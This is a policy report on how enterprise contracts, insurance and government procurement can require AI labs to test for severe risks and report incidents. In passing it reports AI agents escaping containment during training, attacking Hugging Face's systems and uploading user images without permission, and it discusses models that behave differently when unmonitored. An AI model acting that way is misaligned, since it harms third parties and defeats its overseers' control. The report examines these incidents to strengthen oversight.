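Labs answer many security questions by sending an audit report. Anthropic offers its SOC 2 reports to buyers' security, legal and procurement teams. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines how a company protects a service and the data in it. Security is always part of the audit, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The auditor judges the design of the company's controls on one date for a Type I report, and for a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period of months, for example by checking whether former employees lost their access promptly.

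ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess how its systems could affect people, and keep correcting the problems it finds. An outside body checks this and returns for follow-up audits. Anthropic was certified in January 2025.

Neither kind of auditor has to test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, or whether it behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. A lab could protect every customer's files, earn a clean SOC 2 report and still release a model with either problem. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the lab has a process for judging risks, but the lab decides how much risk to accept. The lab also chooses which systems a SOC 2 audit covers. If it includes only the service it sells, the auditor will not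 examine research computers like those where OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

### What the standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to business customers together with Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which covers personal data. OpenAI (2025) has a similar addendum, in force since January 2026. OpenAI's main agreement also has a January 2026 version, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes several clauses from it that match the 2025 text. The main promises compare as follows:

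| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the customer's content | Not allowed | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer agrees |
| Indemnity (paying if someone sues the customer) | Copyright and similar claims over training data and outputs | Similar, with outputs included for enterprise customers | Similar, for listed services |
| Usual limit on other liability | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months or $25,000, whichever is greater |
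| Audit by the customer | Data protection only, normally once a year at the customer's expense | Same, where data law requires it | Data protection only, where data law requires it |
| Notice of changes to the service | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces what the service does | 12 months before ending a service |
| Notice of incidents | Within 48 hours, for breaches of personal data | "Without undue delay", for breaches of personal data | Without undue delay, for breaches of customer data |

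The Google figures for liability and notice come from ConductAtlas's summaries. Google Cloud limits its indemnity for models such as Gemini to generally available versions, so it may not cover a customer who tries an early release.

OpenAI's customers can leave their contract if an update makes the service materially less capable. New safeguards that stopped a model from doing legitimate security work might qualify, but releasing a more dangerous model would not, because that would add to what the service can do.

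Suing for damages would rarely help. A bank that paid OpenAI $5 million last year could usually recover no more than that, unless it proved something like gross negligence. If OpenAI broke a promise to test for biological risks and strangers died, the bank might have no losses of its own to recover. The strangers could not sue under the contract either, because OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights.

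The 2025 agreement also bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. This may help explain why no customer has announced that it left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Similarly, Anthropic lets customers use the results of their own audits only to satisfy regulators or to confirm that Anthropic is following the data addendum.

### What buyers have won so far

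Protection against copyright claims spread quickly once business customers wanted it. In 2023 many companies feared being sued over text or pictures that a model had produced. Microsoft promised in September to cover such claims, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises by the end of the year. Google Cloud applied its promise to existing customers automatically. Buyers got this term because they could easily imagine the cost it protected them from, and because a lab that refused would have looked worse than its competitors.

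The known terms of individual deals also mostly concern data. When Apple added ChatGPT to its devices in 2024, it said OpenAI would not store requests from users who had not signed in to a ChatGPT account. In 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its own models but kept running them on its devices and private cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved business customers have their data deleted almost immediately. Anthropic has separate data terms for American schools, which suggests a whole class of buyers can get different terms.

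The terms of most large contracts are secret. ServiceNow, which sells software to big companies, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports little about the terms beyond ServiceNow's revenue commitment. Some large customers may have obtained safety promises in private, but other buyers can't learn from those what to ask for.

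### When the law makes the buyer ask

If the law requires every bank to ask for a particular contract term, a lab can't credibly tell one bank that nobody else has asked for it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for risks from their technology suppliers.

Under DORA, a bank must list its technology contracts and include certain terms in them. If it uses a lab's model for a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the contract must let the bank and its regulators inspect the lab. The lab must also agree to give notice of anything that could seriously affect the service, help during incidents, and allow enough time for the bank to move to another supplier. If a lab refuses these terms, the bank cannot use it for that function.

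Under DORA, the bank must also be able to end the contract if the supplier shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks. A European bank could argue that the July attack revealed such weaknesses at OpenAI. But DORA exists to keep financial firms running and their data safe, so a bank could not easily use it to demand a test for biological weapons.

Labs can respond by limiting what they are responsible for. OpenAI updated its terms in September 2026 with disclaimers and limitations for its financial services products, according to ConductAtlas. Many banks also buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the cloud company signs the contract and has to pass the bank's demands on to the lab. All three cloud companies were on the EU's first list of technology suppliers critical to finance, published in November 2025, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was.

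Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the maker of a new general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build products on it. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its size and design, and the kinds of data used in training, and it must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do. For the most capable models, labs must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents, but they report these to regulators, so a customer that wants the same information has to negotiate for it.

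### A clause for severe risk

A buyer could ask for the following terms in its order form:

A business can ask an AI lab to agree to outside testing, incident reporting and a right to end the contract. Before the lab released a model more capable than its earlier ones, an outside group that the lab does not control would test whether the model can help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, and whether it tries to escape human control. The lab would give the business a summary approved by the testers, which either party could publish. The lab would also tell the business within 72 hours of learning that one of its models had entered a computer system without permission, escaped the limits meant to contain it or caused serious harm, or that someone had stolen a model. This would include models used only inside the lab. The lab would send a full account within 30 days. If the lab broke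 either promise, or its account of an incident did not satisfy the business, the business could end the contract on 30 days' notice. The lab would refund any unused fees, and the business would owe nothing more.

| Part | Can the buyer check it? | Cost to the lab | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Partly, by asking the testers | Perhaps $10 million, or little if the lab already pays for such tests | Describe existing tests but refuse to delay a release |
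| Incidents | Poorly, if the incident stays inside the lab | Little staff time, but possible damage to its reputation | Report incidents that affect the customer, resist the rest |
| Leaving | Yes, because the buyer uses this right itself | Revenue from customers who leave | Accept it for a broken promise, resist "does not satisfy us" |

The testing promise is easiest to get from a lab that already invites outsiders to test its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The promise would stop the lab from quietly dropping outside testing when a competitor got ahead. A buyer could confirm with the testers that they tested the model, but would struggle to tell a thorough test from a hurried one. The summary should therefore state how long the testers had and whether they could use the model without its safeguards. The clause doesn't require the lab to withhold a model that tests badly. Few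 labs would give a customer that power, but publishing a bad result would make the release harder to defend.

Labs would probably object most to reporting internal incidents, yet the incidents of 2026 show why a buyer needs to hear about them. OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training runs in May and June (Kennedy 2026, *Agentic containment escapes*), but OpenAI gave details only in August. It later disclosed that agents had uploaded 53 user-supplied images to other companies' websites, so an incident inside a lab can affect customers too. But the 72 hours begin only when the lab notices the problem, and a lab that hid an incident might never be caught.

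Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A lab that must write such a report could send a version to customers with little extra work. Anthropic might worry about telling a bank something that could move its own share price before telling the public, so it would want the bank to keep the news confidential for a few days.

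Some contracts already give customers a right to leave. Under OpenAI's data addendum, a customer can object when OpenAI brings in another company to process the customer's data. If they cannot settle the matter within 30 days, the customer may end the affected services and get a refund of fees prepaid for later periods. Similarly, the software company BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* lets its customers stop using Claude immediately if the legal basis for sending data to Anthropic fails.

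Customers on Anthropic's standard terms can already leave at any time, so they would gain little from this part of the clause. It matters to customers who have promised a minimum spend. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer that ends the contract without cause immediately owes the unpaid minimum.

Suppose the bank has spent one year of its three-year contract, leaving $10 million to pay. If there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in the remaining time and a 5% chance that the bank would leave over it, the right to leave costs the lab about

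0.20 × 0.05 × $10,000,000 × 0.75 = $75,000

in expected profit, at the 75% margin used earlier. That is half a percent of the whole contract, so the bank could offer to pay for the right with a slightly smaller discount.

The lab would have more reason to resist this clause if many customers asked for it. If half of the roughly $10.8 billion that Anthropic had under contract in June came with the clause, one badly explained incident would let customers cancel up to $5.4 billion of spending. That risk would also give the lab a strong reason to prevent incidents.

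### Treating the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has advised companies not to rely on labs' promises at all. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he compares a model to an employee with access to important systems who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and writes that a supplier's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility". *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated the advice at a bank's event in Sydney that November.

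A company following Nadella's advice would never depend on one model for an important result. It would decide for itself what each model could access, keep records that the model could not alter, and test the whole system under attack. An authorized person could always stop a model mid-task. The company could do nearly all of this without the lab's agreement, and using several models would also make its threat to leave a lab more credible.

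These precautions protect the company's own systems. They would not stop a criminal from using the same model elsewhere, and a company that felt well protected might care less about how the lab tested the model. The precautions also suit Microsoft, which sells security software and access to many models.

But Nadella also asked for two things that only labs can provide. He wants them to disclose incidents promptly, with lessons shared across the industry, and to keep models' written reasoning readable to people. He called readable reasoning "non-negotiable", although he accepts that it does not always reveal what drives a model's behavior. Labs read this reasoning to look for signs of dangerous plans. If large buyers refused models whose reasoning people could not read, they would protect themselves and help everyone else. Microsoft could start by writing both demands into its contracts with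 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Could buyers create a standard together?

Businesses have created a security standard before. Around 2010, many were nervous about putting their data on Amazon's or Google's computers, and each sent the cloud companies its own security questions. It was cheaper for a cloud company to pay an auditor once than to answer thousands of customers separately. Amazon's cloud business was certified under ISO 27001, a security standard, in 2010, and American accountants introduced the SOC 2 audit soon afterward. Young software companies often pay for a SOC 2 audit because large customers will not sign without one, though no general law requires it.

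Buyers of AI could likewise start by all asking the same short question about outside testing, and insurers might want the same evidence before offering cover. But cloud customers each had a reason to insist on audits, because they were protecting their own data. Their auditors also knew what to look for, since encryption and access lists work much the same way everywhere. Experts still disagree about how to test for some severe AI risks, and a standard written too early could reward labs for passing easy tests. A lab may also release several new models between annual audits.

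Companies can share the work of checking a supplier. Since 2017, European banks and insurers have audited cloud companies jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, and EU financial rules allow such pooled audits. In 2021 the Data & Trust Alliance, whose members included Walmart, Nike and General Motors, published common questions for checking whether suppliers' hiring software was biased. Both groups left each member to negotiate its own contracts. No group of private companies seems to have bargained with an AI lab for tests of severe risks.

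The cost should not stop them. If the roughly 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year with Anthropic split the cost of a $10 million test equally, each would pay $40,000, or less than 0.4% of its annual spending there. They would still have to persuade Anthropic to give the testers access, and each might hope that the others would pay. They would also have to comply with competition law, under which sharing an audit is much safer than agreeing on which lab to boycott.

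## Can insurers make safety a condition of cover?

An insurer has its own reason to demand precautions, because it pays when something goes wrong. It also already collects money from thousands of businesses that face the same risk, whereas customers who want to share the cost of testing a lab's models have to organize themselves first.

### How an insurer changes behavior

When a restaurant owner borrows money for a kitchen, the bank usually insists on fire insurance. The insurer uses records of past fires to set the yearly premium. It may send an inspector, charge less for a kitchen with sprinklers, and refuse to insure one with grease in its ducts. An owner who ignores the inspector can lose the insurance and then the loan.

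A hospital might buy an AI appointment-booking agent only from a software company that has insurance. The insurer could ask the software company for test results on the model inside the agent, and the company would then prefer a lab that could supply them.

Insurers have improved products this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured when boilers often exploded. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits something. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and carmakers redesigned later models to pass. Carmakers don't buy the drivers' policies, just as labs don't buy the policies of businesses that use their models.

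Insurers may also protect people who aren't the lab's customers. If a lab's AI agent damages a company that has never dealt with the lab, that company's insurer can pay the claim and then sue the lab to recover the money. The insurer therefore has a financial interest in the agent's safety.

### Are insurers good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as private regulators in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). People with insurance may take less care, because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers have ways to prevent this and can sometimes control risk better than a government agency or a court. Insurers see claims from thousands of clients, can change a premium faster than a legislature can change a law, and lose money if they misjudge a danger.

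Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have neither the information nor the incentive to make their clients safer. An insurer that pays for research into safer practices can't stop its competitors from copying them, and a client it has helped may switch to a cheaper insurer the next year. Insurers can also profit from covering a dangerous activity without making it safer, as long as their premiums are high enough.

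The history of insurance against hacking supports much of this criticism. For years, insurers sold it on the basis of short questionnaires and did little to check the answers. After an attack, companies often had their lawyers run the investigation to keep the findings confidential in court, which also kept insurers from learning what had gone wrong.

Then ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became so costly that US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in 2021. Many insurers began refusing to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers could demand it because losses were frequent, the precaution was cheap, and clients could show they used it.

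AI does not yet have an equivalent of standard cyber precautions such as multi-factor authentication. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says those precautions did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally benefits if insurers believe they need new evidence, but the precautions clearly can't prevent some AI failures. Multi-factor authentication, for example, wouldn't stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

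### What the new exclusions remove

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they could cover losses it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They added exclusions, which are terms that remove a named kind of loss from a policy, to ordinary policies and sold cyber insurance separately.

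The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property, or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel in its advertising. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

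| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
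| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims over almost any use or development of AI, statements about it, or breaches of AI law |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Berkley's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which, read literally, would include a spam filter.

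The words "arising out of" could also let an insurer refuse a whole claim when AI played only a small part in the job. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for just one estimate, which then contributes to an accident.

Courts might not enforce an exclusion for everything connected with AI. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a lawyers' commentary for insurance buyers, points out that judges read exclusions narrowly and often reject a reading that would leave the buyer with almost no cover. Such a broad exclusion would have that effect if AI becomes part of nearly all office work. No leading case has settled the question.

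### How many policies contain them?

Insurers in most US states file a new policy form with the state regulator before using it. According to Rosanes, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

These figures cover filed forms, not policies. An insurer that filed the same form in 30 states would presumably appear at least 30 times, and "in force" means that the insurer may use the form, not that any policy includes it. AIG, for example, filed generative AI exclusions but told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had no plans to use them at the time. But the figures also leave out specialist insurers that do not have to file their forms.

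Many companies have probably lost some cover, as Kenneally says, but nobody has shown how many. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). There is no public count of policies with Berkley's exclusion.

Some in the industry oppose broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they want insurers to sell it. An insurer that excludes too much may also lose clients to one that covers the risk for a higher premium.

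### Why an exclusion does not ask for a precaution

Suppose two accounting firms use AI to prepare tax returns. One tests the model every month and has a person check each return, while the other does neither. If both firms' insurance policies exclude AI, neither can claim for the AI's mistakes, and the careful firm gets no discount.

An exclusion still gives both firms a general reason to be careful, since they will have to pay for any damage themselves. In theory, it could make them more careful than full insurance would. But a small firm may not know which precautions work, and an exclusion provides no guidance. The firm might use less AI instead. The lab would then lose a sale but have no more reason to test its models better.

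A policy with conditions can reward a particular precaution. The insurer could charge $10,000 a year if a person checks every return and $20,000 if nobody does, or refuse to pay if the firm skips the check it promised. It could also exempt models that have passed a named test from the exclusion. Labs would then have a reason to pass the test, because their customers would otherwise lose their cover.

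### What specialist insurers test

A few companies already sell insurance for AI failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An agent's seller must meet requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the seller's practices, and at least once a quarter testers try to make the agent leak data, give false answers or misbehave in other ways. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, got insurance for its voice agents after they had gone through more than 5,000 such tests.

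Armilla, a Canadian company, sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a model before insuring it and can pay for losses if the model later performs worse. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The German company Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. A developer promises its customers a certain error rate, Munich Re examines the developer's tests and data, and the policy pays if the system exceeds that rate.

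| Product | What it mainly tests | Limit of cover | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 and AIUC's insurance | Whether an agent is secure, reliable and hard to misuse | Up to $50 million advertised | The company selling the agent |
| Armilla | Whether a model performs as expected | Up to $25 million advertised | The company using or selling the model |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Whether a system meets a promised error rate | Set in each contract | The developer making the promise |

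A lab could apply for any of these, but most buyers build products on other companies' models or use those models at work. They can restrict what an agent may do, add filters and have a person approve its decisions, but they cannot retrain the lab's model or inspect how it behaves inside the lab.

AIUC-1 requires safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But a company can meet this requirement by documenting safeguards that already exist, including those the lab built into the model. If hundreds of companies needed such documents for their certificates, labs would have a good reason to provide them. That would make it easier for buyers to ask for the same evidence, but the documents would not show that the safeguards work against a determined attacker.

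*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, says specialist AI policies are not yet widely adopted. Few labs can therefore be losing customers because they lack a certificate.

### Why the premium says little about catastrophe

In a simple model, the premium is

premium = p × min(L, K) × (1 + m)

where p is the chance of a loss in a year, L is its size and K is the most the policy will pay. The expression min(L, K) means whichever of the two is smaller. The loading, m, is the insurer's addition for expenses, profit and the cost of keeping money in reserve.

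The table uses invented figures to compare a chatbot that gives a business's customers bad advice with a disaster caused by a lab's model. For the disaster, it shows a policy capped at $300 million and an imaginary one with no cap.

| | Chatbot error | Disaster, capped policy | Disaster, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss | $200,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
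| Most the insurer would pay | $200,000 | $300 million | $100 billion |
| Loading | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Yearly premium | $28,000 | $600,000 | $200 million |
| Saving if a precaution halves the chance | $14,000 | $300,000 | $100 million |

If better testing costs $8,000 a year, the business saves more than that on its premium. A lab that spends $10 million a year to halve the chance of the disaster prevents $50 million of expected harm, but saves only $300,000 on the premium for its capped policy. The premium would be the same if the disaster were ten times as large, because the insurer would still pay no more than $300 million.

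The insurer also has trouble learning whether the precaution works when disasters are rare. Among 1,000 businesses with chatbots, it would expect about 100 claims a year without the precaution and 50 with it, so it would soon notice the difference. But ten labs observed for ten years would probably have no disaster with or without the precaution. The chance of that would be about 90% if each lab's yearly risk were 0.1%, and 95% if the precaution halved that risk.

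Small losses can be catastrophic for an insurer if they all happen at once. Suppose it sells the chatbot policy to 10,000 businesses and collects $280 million in premiums. If the chatbots' errors are independent, it will pay about $200 million in a typical year. If all the chatbots use the same model, and that model fails everywhere one year in ten, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $2 billion in the bad one. The average annual payout is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

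Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An insurer could respond by asking each lab for proof that it tests updates before sending them to everyone, which would help customers. But it could instead limit how many clients it covers who use the same lab's models, and it doesn't need the lab's agreement to do that.

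### How the labs insure themselves

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), which summarized a Financial Times report. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

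PYMNTS reported that OpenAI discussed putting investors' money into a captive, an insurance company owned by the client it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it leaves the risk with the lab's owners. Unless the captive buys further cover from an outside insurer, the arrangement gives nobody independent a reason to inspect the lab.

Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full cost of its settlement, according to Sellers (*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The company also told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI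 Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

An insurer's refusal has little effect on a company that can operate without insurance. Anthropic has large cash reserves, and neither lab stopped releasing models because its cover was too small.

Insurance for directors and officers may give insurers more influence, because it protects the people who approve a release. Shareholders can sue them personally if they hide a danger and the share price then collapses. Sellers reports that the cost of this insurance is rising for Anthropic. Before renewing a policy, an insurer could ask whether the board had seen the results of outside safety tests. Directors would be reluctant to serve without cover. No insurer is publicly known to have made a lab's cover depend on such tests. If insurers use Berkley's exclusion instead, they will give up this chance to ask for safety tests.

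### Should governments make labs buy insurance?

Most countries require drivers to have liability insurance, so that a driver without savings can still compensate a victim. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a similar rule for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have capped compensation for one incident at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability law it proposed in 2022 and abandoned that proposal in 2025.

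Those limits might suit a faulty delivery robot but not a disaster that kills thousands of people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way to deal with larger risks in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Labs would have to carry insurance that increased with the dangerous abilities of their models. When a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would make the lab pay extra for the risk it had taken. If an attack by a lab's agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the extra payment would be

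$100,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $10,000,000

An insurer can afford to pay $10 million, and it would have a reason to prevent near misses, which are more common than disasters. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. Some American states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers from paying damages meant to punish, so the law there would have to change before insurers could cover the extra payment.

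Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a model. Under a 1957 US law, the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Each operator can therefore lose money because of another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings can affect what a plant pays for insurance.

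A shared fund would give AI labs a similar reason to inspect one another. If four labs each promised $10 billion, the fund would total $40 billion, and any lab could lose its share through a competitor's mistake. But the labs compete fiercely, and might use the inspections to learn each other's secrets or to demand rules that suited themselves. Smaller developers might also be unable to afford such a commitment.

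The nuclear system has a limit too. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than $150 billion, about ten times what the American fund could pay. Critics regard the gap as a subsidy, because operators keep the profits while victims or taxpayers bear the largest losses. In a second 2024 paper, Trout suggested that the government could insure AI disasters too large for private insurers and charge labs according to their risk. Officials would still have to estimate that risk, but they could order a lab to undergo tests, which a private insurer can't do if the lab is willing to go without cover.

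Liability insurance also pays only when the law would hold the lab responsible. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, victims may struggle to prove that the lab was negligent or that the attack would have failed without the model. A law requiring labs to buy insurance would change little in such a case unless it also made them liable. If insurers competed to sell the required policies, a lab could choose the insurer with the easiest tests, so a government would also need to set a minimum standard for those tests.

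## What safety terms do governments set when they buy AI?

Governments have so far used their purchasing rules mostly to protect official data, avoid depending on one supplier and, in the United States, keep out what the Trump administration calls "woke AI". Most business contracts protect the buyer, but a government also has a reason to ask for terms that protect the public, because it answers to citizens who would suffer in an AI disaster even if they had never used a chatbot.

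### Why a government is a different kind of buyer

In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution is worth 12.5 cents to each person in the world. The lab's customers gain far too little to pay for it, but the 340 million people of the United States gain about $43 million, the EU's 450 million about $56 million, and the UK's nearly 70 million about $9 million. If each government counted only its own citizens' gains, none could justify paying for the precaution alone, but the three could share the cost and come out slightly ahead.

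The official who orders chatbots for a ministry sees none of that gain. They have a budget for office software and will buy much as a company would, unless someone more senior writes public safety into the purchasing rules.

Governments also publish their standard terms, while most large private contracts are secret. A small company that cannot afford to negotiate with a lab can copy a clause that government lawyers have already written. Suppliers take these terms seriously because governments buy so much. US federal agencies spend around $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds, and public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion.

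### Two White House memoranda

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum by OMB's director, Vought (2025), sets general terms for buying AI. The memorandum, known as M-25-22, replaced one from the Biden administration and covers contracts that agencies began advertising at the end of September 2025 or later.

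Its firmest term is that contracts must permanently forbid the supplier from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic information without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should also use American AI as much as they can, test products in realistic conditions before buying, and make sure they can move their data to another supplier.

M-25-22 also tells agencies to identify "high-impact" uses early, meaning those where the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects, such as who gets a loan or how to run a power grid. The label depends on how the agency uses the model, so a model that could help a terrorist design a virus would not be high-impact if the agency only used it to summarize letters.

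The second memorandum, M-26-04, is mainly about politics. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed that December and explains how agencies should write the principles into contracts. If a supplier breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency should be able to terminate the contract for default.

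Agencies must also ask the supplier for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. The system cards that leading labs publish often include results of tests for help with biological weapons and hacking. Agencies buying under M-26-04 therefore get some evidence about severe risks, though they only have to use it to judge bias. A footnote lets them use the same documents to compare bids more broadly if they announce the criteria in advance.

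The terms are weakest on checking whether suppliers comply. Hickok (2026) objected that M-26-04 lets suppliers evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. Many agencies also buy through resellers, who can pass on only the information the lab chooses to give them. Neither memorandum covers purchases for national security systems, which are likely to include some of the most dangerous uses of AI. M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

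### A license for any lawful purpose

The General Services Administration (GSA) turned these policies into a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published the draft on March 6, 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's or developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the developer to retrain the model.

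GSA's draft terms would have released the buyer from the lab's own rules, whereas most safety terms let a buyer hold a lab to a promise. If a lab's policy forbade mass surveillance that the law allows, the lab could neither enforce that policy nor withdraw the license in protest. The draft was also hard to reconcile with M-26-04, which tells agencies to ask for a lab's acceptable use policy, because it would have overridden much of what those policies contain.

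Other parts of the draft would have helped a careful buyer by requiring suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, give the government a way for people to intervene, and summarize the steps a system took to reach its answer. Suppliers would also have had to tell the government about any change that weakened the model's safeguards within seven days of identifying it.

After suppliers protested, GSA left the clause out of its next contract update and gave them until April 3 to comment, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

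### What GSA withdrew and what it kept

GSA published a much narrower draft in June, which the law firm Crowell compared with the earlier version in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new license covered only the purposes and work in each contract. A preference for American models replaced the ban on foreign ones. A supplier would also get written notice and a chance to fix a political bias problem before it owed anything for a canceled contract.

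PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but still called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised objections.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. The clause is a "class deviation", a change an agency makes to its purchasing rules before completing the formal process, and it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalog of prenegotiated contracts, in November.

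| Term | March draft | Later change | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on government data | Forbidden | June draft kept the ban | Data |
| Uses the license allows | Any lawful government purpose | June draft limited it to the contract's purposes | Politics, and severe risk if it overrides safeguards |
| Foreign AI | Banned | June draft preferred American models; final clause eased the rule for fully open models | Origin |
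| Truthful and neutral answers | Both "unbiased AI" principles | Final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | Politics and reliability |
| Replacement of a model | Early access to the new one, for 30 days if it is a major version | Final clause still provides early access | Reliability |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Final clause kept it | Reliability, and partly severe risk |
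| Reports within 72 hours | Security incidents | Final clause requires reports of material violations of the clause | Data |
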